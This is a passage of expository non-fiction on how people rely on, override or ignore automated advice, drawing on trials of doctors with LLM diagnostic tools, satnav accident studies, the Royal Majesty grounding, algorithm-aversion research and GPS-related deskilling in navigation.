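We can learn little about professionals from studies that used birds and hotel reviews. The best recent trials with professionals are in medicine, and they use written cases instead of real patients.

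In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors who could consult an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 surprisingly did not diagnose significantly better than doctors without it, and they did much worse than the chatbot alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to work with a doctor. The doctor and the system each analysed the case, and the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with it before answering.

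Seventy American doctors averaged 75 percent with their usual reference sources, 82 percent if they gave their own answer before seeing the system's, and 85 percent if they saw the system's first. The system alone averaged 87 percent. The difference between 85 and 87 could easily be due to chance, so the doctors who saw the system's answer first may have matched the system, but there is no sign that they improved on it.

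The doctors who saw the system's view first did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, even though answering first is meant to reduce over-reliance. That makes sense if the advice is usually good, because people then gain more from accepting it than they lose by following its occasional mistakes. The same order may not suit a weaker tool.

The system was also less independent when it went second, which limits how many of the doctor's errors it can catch. In a sample of 58 cases checked by Everett and colleagues, the system's supposedly separate list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answers, compared with 3 percent when it went first.

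Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to work out the override sum. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the answer of a system called CORA with extracts from medical texts, and then kept or changed their own. They improved from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. CORA itself was right 87.5 percent of the time. Over the 736 decisions, the sum is

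644 + 31 − 67 = 608.

The doctors repaired 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or 34 percent, and spoiled 67 of its 644 successes, or 10 percent. Their repair rate was about three times their spoiling rate. Because CORA had seven times as many successes as errors, the repair rate needed to be seven times the spoiling rate for the doctors to match CORA's accuracy alone.

In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one, so most of the loss came from doctors turning down good advice. They turned down good advice less often than bad, but not by enough to prevent the loss. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the question. The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only those for which it had found enough relevant text.

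A third trial shows how much a tool can help when doctors start out knowing very little. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called RaDaR with 76 doctors from neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics. Each doctor had five cases of rare disease to diagnose. Without help, they correctly diagnosed about one case in eight. Doctors with a web search reached 28 percent, and those who also had RaDaR reached 49.4 percent in about the same time. However, doctors with RaDaR reported high confidence in 65.9 percent of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1 percent for those with web search alone.

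RaDaR's trial compares two groups of doctors, so it is good evidence that the tool helps them, but it can't show whether doctors using the tool do better than the tool alone. Many medical studies have this limitation. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten qualifying studies published up to June 2025. In the two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, AI added about 5 points to doctors' scores, but the predicted range for a new study runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Doctors with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

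By late 2026, the models in these trials were well behind the best available. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA with GPT-5, released in 2025, on a larger set of similar questions, and it got 93 percent right. To do better than a tool that accurate, doctors would need to correct its wrong answers at more than 13 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones.

The expert can also contribute before the software answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at its high setting, scored about 79 percent on 61 cases alone and 88 percent after receiving context from an expert. This is the clearest sign in recent medical work that doctors can add something to a strong model. But as the title indicates, a clinician's input can also lead the model towards harmful recommendations, so the benefit again depends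 on the expert being right.

### Why drivers believe their overrides work

Outside experiments, most people judge from memory whether overriding a tool helped. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, surveyed 1,601 drivers in 2026. According to *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*, an article in the taxi trade publication TaxiPoint, 89 percent of satnav users sometimes ignore the directions, and 84 percent of those said that doing so worked out. TaxiPoint took this as support for local road knowledge.

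But these drivers, too, rarely learn how long the route they rejected would have taken. A fair test needs a second car to drive that route at the same time, as in the paired trips in the study of New York taxis.

The RAC's figure could be high even if most decisions to override the satnav fail. Suppose that ignoring the satnav saves time on only one trip in five. After eight attempts, 83 percent of drivers would have had at least one success. If drivers answered the survey with their best example in mind, that alone could produce a result close to the RAC's.

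Some of the other answers are more informative, because they concern mistakes that drivers can recognise without knowing how long another route would have taken. Fifty-two percent said their satnav sometimes missed traffic jams ahead, and 11 percent said it had sent them the wrong way down a one-way street.

### Overrides at work

A firm can't see how a rejected applicant would have done, and a court can't see whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. Researchers have found ways around these missing outcomes in several fields, and their findings about the experts are mixed.

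*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. People hired with the help of the test stayed in the job about 15 percent longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available ended up with workers who left sooner.

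A few of the managers' exceptions may have been good, but on average they would have done better to follow the test more often. This matches the older finding that clinicians who could overrule a statistical formula made more wrong corrections than right ones. The result might not hold for senior posts, because a manager filling a simple job after a short interview may have little private information to add.

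Whether overriding an algorithm improves decisions can depend on the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm that predicted pretrial misconduct and recommended whether to release or detain each defendant. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

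An average across all judges would hide the ones whose overrides improve on the tool's advice. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make those judges' decisions worse. A court could in principle let only the successful judges override, but it would need a long record to identify them. If a judge's overrides are right 60 percent of the time and chance would give 50 percent, it takes about 100 overrides with known results before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

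The best evidence that experts add something to a tool comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who answer the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it.

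The hotline staff had other evidence, such as the caller's account, so they could sense that a score did not fit the family. A human check should catch this kind of error, and a system that acted on the score alone would have had no protection against it. The study does not show that staff improved on scores that the software had calculated correctly, and a person can notice that a tool has broken down and still be poor at correcting it when it works.

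In business forecasting, the size of an override may help show whether it is useful. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, examined four supply-chain companies whose staff adjusted a computer's demand forecasts. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate and larger ones to improve them, according to *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). Someone who doubles a forecast probably knows of a reason, such as a planned promotion, but a 2 percent increase may just be tinkering. A firm could therefore ask staff to adjust a forecast only when they can name a specific reason for a large change.

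### Combining answers by rule

A person can give a separate answer, which a fixed rule combines with the tool's, instead of overriding the tool. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups with both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different errors.

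Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is then right 89.6 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80 percent of the time. Adding a person to a group of similar AI systems, or an AI system to a group of doctors, helps by making the errors less alike.

People find it hard to weigh a tool's prediction against their own judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. But a radiologist and an AI system looking at the same scan may both misread the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent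 readings.

A fixed rule avoids both mistakes, provided someone has measured how accurate each adviser is and how often they are wrong on the same cases. It suits decisions that can wait for several opinions, such as a difficult diagnosis, better than those that must be made immediately, such as choosing a lane at a junction. It also cannot give extra weight to a doctor who knows something about the patient that the others don't, unless she tells them before they answer.

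## When people follow wrong advice or ignore good advice

Over-reliance is easier to notice than under-reliance. When a lorry driver follows a satnav under a bridge that is too low, the lorry blocks the road and may get into the newspaper, but journalists don't report it when a driver ignores good directions and gets home six minutes late.

### Satnav accidents in the news

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, studied newspaper reports of serious incidents involving satnavs and map apps. They had first asked police departments and American transport agencies for official records, but nobody kept any. They then searched a news database for English-language articles published since 2010 and found 408 relevant ones. After they removed opinion pieces and stories repeated from other papers, 158 incidents remained.

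Two of the researchers, both trained in geography and computer science, sorted the incidents by type, seriousness and cause. They first classified 40 of the articles separately and compared results to check that they were applying the categories the same way, then divided up the rest.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
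| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour, for example to the wrong address | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

Fifty-two people died in these incidents. Other incidents were only a nuisance, such as when a group of skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away.

About 120 of the articles gave enough detail to identify what had gone wrong with the technology. In 64 of those incidents (53 percent), the map included the road but had a fact about it missing or wrong. The most common were the road's width or surface, in 30 incidents, and the clearance under a bridge, in 17. Missing or misplaced roads contributed to only five. Without data on a bridge's clearance, a route engine will treat the road as equally suitable for a car and a lorry.

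Drivers can often see that a lane is too narrow or a track too muddy, so some of these incidents probably involved over-reliance. But where the articles showed whether the driver was local, 78 percent of the incidents involved someone from outside the area, who had less local knowledge to check the satnav's directions against. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area and "just thought it was okay". In Nevada, a device offered a Canadian couple a choice of routes without the information they needed to choose between them. They took the "shortest", which led onto a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

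Other incidents had little to do with bad routes. One driver was told to turn right at night where a railway ran alongside a slip road, and turned onto the railway. In 21 of the fatal incidents the driver was distracted, and one of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The total of 158 therefore includes incidents that were not caused by trusting a satnav too much.

The study also can't show how often satnavs cause accidents. Nobody knows what share of incidents reach the newspapers, which tend to favour deaths and odd stories. If a driver dies alone on a remote track, there may be no witness to report that a satnav was involved. To calculate a rate, the researchers would also need to know how many trips people made with satnavs. To judge whether the devices do more harm than good, they would need to know how many accidents satnavs prevent. The mix of incidents is uncertain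 too. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 percent of the crashes in the news reports but only 15 percent of those in a sample of American police records. Satnavs may cause more accidents of this kind, or editors may prefer unusual crashes, such as a lorry wedged under a bridge, to ordinary collisions at junctions.

### Seventeen miles off course

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had a day and a half to notice that they were off course, whereas drivers who follow a satnav into trouble may have only seconds. The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

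The official American accident report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. This method doesn't allow for sideways drift, and wind and current pushed the ship off its track by about half a nautical mile every hour.

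The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship exactly where it should have been. After a one-second series of chirps from the receiver, the only sign of trouble was the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's position from the same screen every hour to plot it on a paper chart, but all of them said they had not noticed the letters.

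The autopilot had an alarm for bad GPS data. It estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if the GPS position differed from that estimate by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions agreed and were both wrong. The hourly plots on the chart couldn't reveal the error either, because they used the same GPS positions as the map on the screen.

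The officers had several independent ways to find the error.

| Source of information | What happened | What it would have told them |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Nobody systematically compared it with the GPS | The ship's true position |
| Depth alarm | Left on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 | The water was too shallow, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
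| Buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes | The chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy, but glare kept him from seeing it directly | It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles away |
| Next buoy in the lanes | The second officer never saw it but told the captain he had | The ship was not in the lanes |
| Lookouts | They reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing | Nantucket and its shoals were close |

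The second officer said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He thought the radar might have failed to pick it up. The captain visited the bridge twice during that watch and looked at the chart and the map, and both matched what the second officer had told him.

This was automation bias in both its forms. The officers missed a fault because no alarm drew their attention to it, and then gave the map more weight than reports from people looking at the sea. The NTSB blamed the officers in part, but also criticised the company's training and procedures and the design of the equipment. On earlier voyages, when the GPS signal was poor, the map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded, so the officers had reason to expect an obvious warning if the GPS failed.

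### Why people stop checking

People pay less attention to equipment that rarely needs it. The maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in monitoring a system that worked perfectly. The NTSB had already investigated several air accidents in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments while the automation flew the plane.

A good record also makes checking seem like a waste of effort, and sometimes it is. In the earlier van example, the satnav chose a street that was too narrow once in 200 trips, and the driver caught nine in ten of these mistakes. If getting stuck delays the driver by an hour, checking saves an average of 60 × 0.9 / 200 = 0.27 minutes per trip, or about 16 seconds, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the satnav became ten times more reliable, even a two-second check would take more time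 than it saved.

Far more was at stake on the Royal Majesty. Suppose it took a minute to compare the GPS with Loran-C. If the officers had done so every hour of the ship's three years in service, they would have spent about 440 hours and avoided a loss of $7 million. That calculation relies on hindsight, but even if only one ship in a hundred had such an accident in three years, each hour of checking would still have saved about $160 on average. Yet an officer could have made the comparison thousands of times without finding anything wrong. The NTSB thought the officers may therefore have considered a second source of position unnecessary. It recommended that the equipment compare independent receivers and sound an alarm until someone switches it off.

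Experiments also suggest that people become less vigilant when a tool has a good record. Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), concluded that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may still do better overall with the more accurate system, since it gives them fewer wrong answers to accept.

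Sometimes users spot a mistake but find it too much trouble to correct. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 2,784 people, who checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias. An employer who requires a written reason for every override could unintentionally discourage corrections in the same way.

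Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics did. People who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier found more of the errors and were more accurate overall. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they work.

Fear of blame can make a person follow advice they doubt. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If the recommended route goes badly, the driver may feel that the satnav made the mistake, whereas a detour is plainly the driver's own decision. In the earlier roadworks example, avoiding route A is worthwhile if the chance of a closure is above one third. Suppose the driver's manager complains about every needless detour, and the driver would give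 up ten minutes to avoid a complaint. A needless detour is then as bad for the driver as losing 12 minutes, instead of 2. The threshold rises to 12 / (12 + 4), or 75 percent, so a driver who is 60 percent sure of the closure will still take route A.

The Royal Majesty's officers did not say that they feared blame for doubting the GPS, so this explanation may not apply to them. Accountability can also make people rely less on automation, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found for people who were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who wants drivers to use their judgement should therefore hold them responsible for how well their decisions turn out overall rather than for whether they followed the screen.

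### When the AI is nearly always wrong

Over-reliance is usually hard to tell from sensible trust, because following a good tool is the right thing to do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions that its AI system almost always answered wrongly. The questions were about small visual details in films that people rarely write about online, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each received six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

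In one of the first experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those who could ask the AI for help. Three later experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last two experiments, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question.

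| How AI advice appeared | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, 27.5 percent of answers were correct without AI and 9.2 percent with it. If people had used the AI only when they had no answer of their own, they would have got as many right as they would without it. They must have given up correct answers or stopped looking for them, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose with AI from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

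The payments made people ask the AI for help less often and answer more accurately, but people with AI were still much less willing to say "I don't know" than people without it. When advice was available on request, participants with money at stake got 16 percent of the answers right and 76 percent wrong, losing an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

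Beck and colleagues, by contrast, found that bonuses had no consistent effect. The two tasks were very different, but the results may differ because Marcoccia and colleagues also charged participants for mistakes, which gave participants a reason to hold back when they were unsure.

The experiments are less informative about ordinary advice, which is usually better than the advice participants received. Marcoccia and colleagues recognise that people might behave differently with an AI that is mostly right. Fewer "I don't know" answers could then be an improvement, since a person who was stuck would now have a good answer. The researchers also argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was so poor, but the participants had no easy way of knowing that. The system, Step 3.5 Flash, was fairly weak, and three stronger models that the researchers tried often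 correctly answered every question except the hardest. Someone used to good chatbots could reasonably have expected this one to be good too.

The participants were also ordinary people paid a small fee to answer film trivia online, and they had little to rely on except a vague memory of the film.

### Pathologists and a 25 percent line

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images belonged to a tumour. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with the help of an AI system. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

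The study used a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure, because one common DNA sequencing method needs at least that share of tumour cells.

Of the 560 estimates people made with AI, 38 moved from the correct side of the line to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI's mistake. The researchers report this 7 percent as the rate of automation bias. The 560 estimates include those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Another 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the correct side, also in agreement with the AI.

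By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the average estimate moved closer to the truth. Without the ten-second limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can hold because an estimate can become more accurate and still move to the wrong side of the 25 percent cutoff. If the true figure is 27 percent, a pathologist might first estimate 45 percent, then revise it to 24 after seeing an AI estimate of 20. The error falls from 18 points to 3, but the new estimate is below 25, so it counts as a mistake and might lead a laboratory to reject a usable sample.

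The AI may not have caused all 38 errors or all 29 corrections. People often give different estimates when they see the same image twice, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

There were 19 of these errors with the time limit and 19 without it. The errors seemed larger with the limit, averaging 28 points instead of 19, though there were too few cases to be sure. The time limit also increased the weight people gave to the AI. On average, they moved 54 percent of the way from their own estimate to the AI's when they were rushed, compared with 48 percent when they had time. This fits the idea that people lean more on advice when their attention is limited.

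More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protected them from its mistakes but may also have led them to reject good advice. Rosbach and colleagues noticed that participants in general seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. The same group of professionals can rely on a tool too much in some cases and too little in others.

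Experiments using film trivia probably overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Among the studies that did find bias, the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. But experts can also follow bad advice. The Royal Majesty's officers were experienced and doing their real jobs, and airline pilots have fallen back on a poor suggested route when they found a fault in their own.

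### Giving up on a tool that makes mistakes

Relying too little on an advisory tool can be as deadly as relying on it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

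Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the idea well known in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They could then tie a bonus payment to either their own predictions or a statistical model's. Participants forgave their own errors more readily than the model's. Those who had first watched the model make predictions, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they had.

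Losing faith in a tool after one error can be reasonable. Suppose a driver has a new satnav and thinks it equally likely to be a good one, which picks a bad route 10 percent of the time, or a poor one, which does so 40 percent of the time. If the first route is bad, the chance that the satnav is a poor one rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent, so the driver has good reason to be wary. But if the bad route comes after 20 good ones, the chance that the satnav is poor is only about 0.1 percent, because a poor one would almost never pick 20 good routes in a row. A driver who gives up on it at that point is giving one vivid failure too much weight.

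When a tool's failures follow a pattern, users can limit their distrust to the cases where it fails. A driver in Samson and Sumi's study who had learned to distrust Waze on one small road could still trust it elsewhere.

Logg, Minson and Moore reached a very different conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then gave them advice they could use to revise their answers. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Rosbach and colleagues put the average shift towards the algorithm's answer at about 45 percent, compared with about 30 percent in most research on advice.

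Much of the conflict between the two papers disappears because they tested different situations. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found came from seeing an algorithm fail. The results also depend on whose judgement the algorithm is compared with, since people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but still prefer themselves to both. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts for a living, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

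More recent research examines when each tendency is stronger. In their review, Beck and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task and the user's knowledge of AI. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. A visitor who has used a satnav for a week without trouble may follow it down a farm track, while a commuter sent into a traffic jam on the first morning may never use it again, even if the two devices are equally good.

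Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied both tendencies in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a new tool could therefore turn aversion into over-reliance if it makes people comfortable with the tool without teaching them where it fails.

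Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design reveals both over-reliance and under-reliance. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better than the public's did.

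The cadets' training in AI and combat decision-making may explain the difference. But West Point also selects its students, fewer than half of the cadets invited to take part completed the survey, and the two groups differed in nationality as well as training. The test was a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes, so it can't show how the cadets would behave under the kind of stress the Vincennes crew faced.

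## What happens to skill when advice is always at hand

An expert can correct a tool's errors only while she keeps her skill. In an earlier example, the better expert raised a tool's total from 900 right decisions in 1,000 to 920 by correcting 40 errors and overturning 20 correct answers. If years of accepting advice weaken her judgement until she corrects 20 errors and overturns 40 correct answers, the total falls to 880, and her employer would do better to use the tool without her. A trial in her first year would not have revealed this decline.

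Skill also matters when the tool fails or doesn't suit the conditions. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) mentions the Inuit of northern Canada, who traditionally navigate by the wind, the snowdrifts and the stars. The most direct route there is rarely the best, because it may not be safe, and a traveller who depends too heavily on GPS can die if the device fails.

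Deskilling is the loss of an unaided ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the task instead. A visitor who follows a satnav around Leeds for a week and then can't find the station hasn't learned Leeds, but may be as good at learning towns as ever. Someone who could once get to know any town with a paper map, but no longer can after ten years of satnavs, has lost a more general ability. A driver who gets lost for two days when her phone breaks, but is fine by the end of the week, still has the ability and only needed time to recover it. Her employer just has to put up with a bad week, whereas a driver who has lost the ability needs retraining.

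### Following directions without learning the way

People seem to learn less about a place when something guides them through it. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment in which Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used maps, and the third had no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. At the end of each route, the walkers estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape. The GPS group did worse at both than the third group, though some of that gap probably comes from the extra walk.

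*Smartphones and Cognition* describes a driving simulation by Burnett and Lee in which half of the participants studied a map for as long as they liked and then drove to a destination. The others saw the map for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. The guided drivers learned less about the neighbourhood, but they had also spent less time with the map, so it is hard to attribute this to the directions themselves. Still, real satnav users don't study a map first either.

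Brain scans suggest one reason for the difference. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, taught 24 volunteers the layout of 26 streets in Soho, London. They studied the area at home for a week and then toured it for two hours. The next day they watched ten films of walks through those streets while in a scanner. In five films, they had to work out the route to a destination and press a button before each junction to show which way they would go. In the other five, the screen told them which button to press.

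The hippocampus is a brain region used in memory and navigation. When volunteers finding their own way entered a new street, activity at the back of the right hippocampus rose if that street had more connections than the last one and fell if it had fewer. When a film forced them to take a detour, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning, increased with the number of streets they had to consider. Neither pattern appeared when the volunteers were following instructions.

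This does not show that satnavs harm the brain, because people with nothing to plan would not be expected to show planning activity. The volunteers also already knew the streets and did not use an actual satnav, and the researchers did not test whether they remembered less from the films with instructions.

### Does heavy use weaken the ability itself?

Someone who learns little on guided trips might still learn quickly with the satnav off. To find out, Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them explore two virtual mazes unaided.

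In one maze, 12 paths, some with an object at the end, led from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which one to take from each pair. The researchers then changed the pairs. Participants could still find the right path if they had learned where it lay in the landscape, but went wrong if they had learned a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids".

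People who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse on several measures. Hours of use had a correlation of −0.22 with the quality of the maps people drew from memory and −0.26 with the number of landmarks they noticed, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Squared, these correlations mean that GPS use could account for only 5 to 7 percent of the differences between people on these two measures.

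Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most in drawing maps (correlation −0.52) and in one part of the first maze test (−0.68). Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations of this kind and found seven that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But with only 13 people, the true correlation for the maze test could lie anywhere between −0.10 and −0.91.

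A correlation also doesn't show which came first, since poor navigators have more reason to use a satnav. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely to explain their results, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance in the mazes. In one maze they were unrelated to any result, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes once the pairs changed. A person could therefore get lost often enough to want a satnav without reporting a poor sense of direction. Dahmani and Bohbot also caution against strong conclusions.

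Larger collections of evidence show a weaker link between GPS use and poor navigation. The University of Padua's *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* reports that Laura Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled 18 of them. People who used GPS more tended to have a less accurate mental picture of their surroundings and a lower opinion of their sense of direction. PsyPost reports that these associations were very weak, and that the researchers think people with weaker navigation skills may also be more inclined to rely on GPS. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study that found no link between reliance on GPS and wayfinding ability.

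*How is GPS used?* lists other studies in which people who depended on GPS were more anxious about navigating and less inclined to explore. Anxiety seems more likely to lead people to buy a satnav than to result from owning one, though both could be true. A convincing test would have to assign some drivers to give up their satnavs for a year or more and compare them with drivers who kept theirs.

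### Taxi drivers and the Knowledge

London's taxi drivers learn to find their way without a satnav. To get a licence for the whole city, they have to pass the Knowledge, a series of oral exams on the streets and landmarks within six miles of Charing Cross. Candidates learn 320 set routes and the places around each end, which usually takes three or four years.

Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London’s Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 trainees before they began and 59 of them again three or four years later. By then, 39 of the 59 had qualified and 20 had not. The two groups' brains had looked alike at the start, but those who qualified now had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus. The trainees who failed showed no such change, nor did 31 people who had never trained. Because they scanned the same people twice, this is much better evidence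 of cause than the GPS correlations, although nobody assigned the trainees to pass or fail.

Maguire, Woollett and Spiers (2006) compared London taxi drivers with London bus drivers, who deal with the same traffic but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, which suggests that driving in London all day does not have this effect by itself. Like someone following a satnav, a bus driver does not choose the route.

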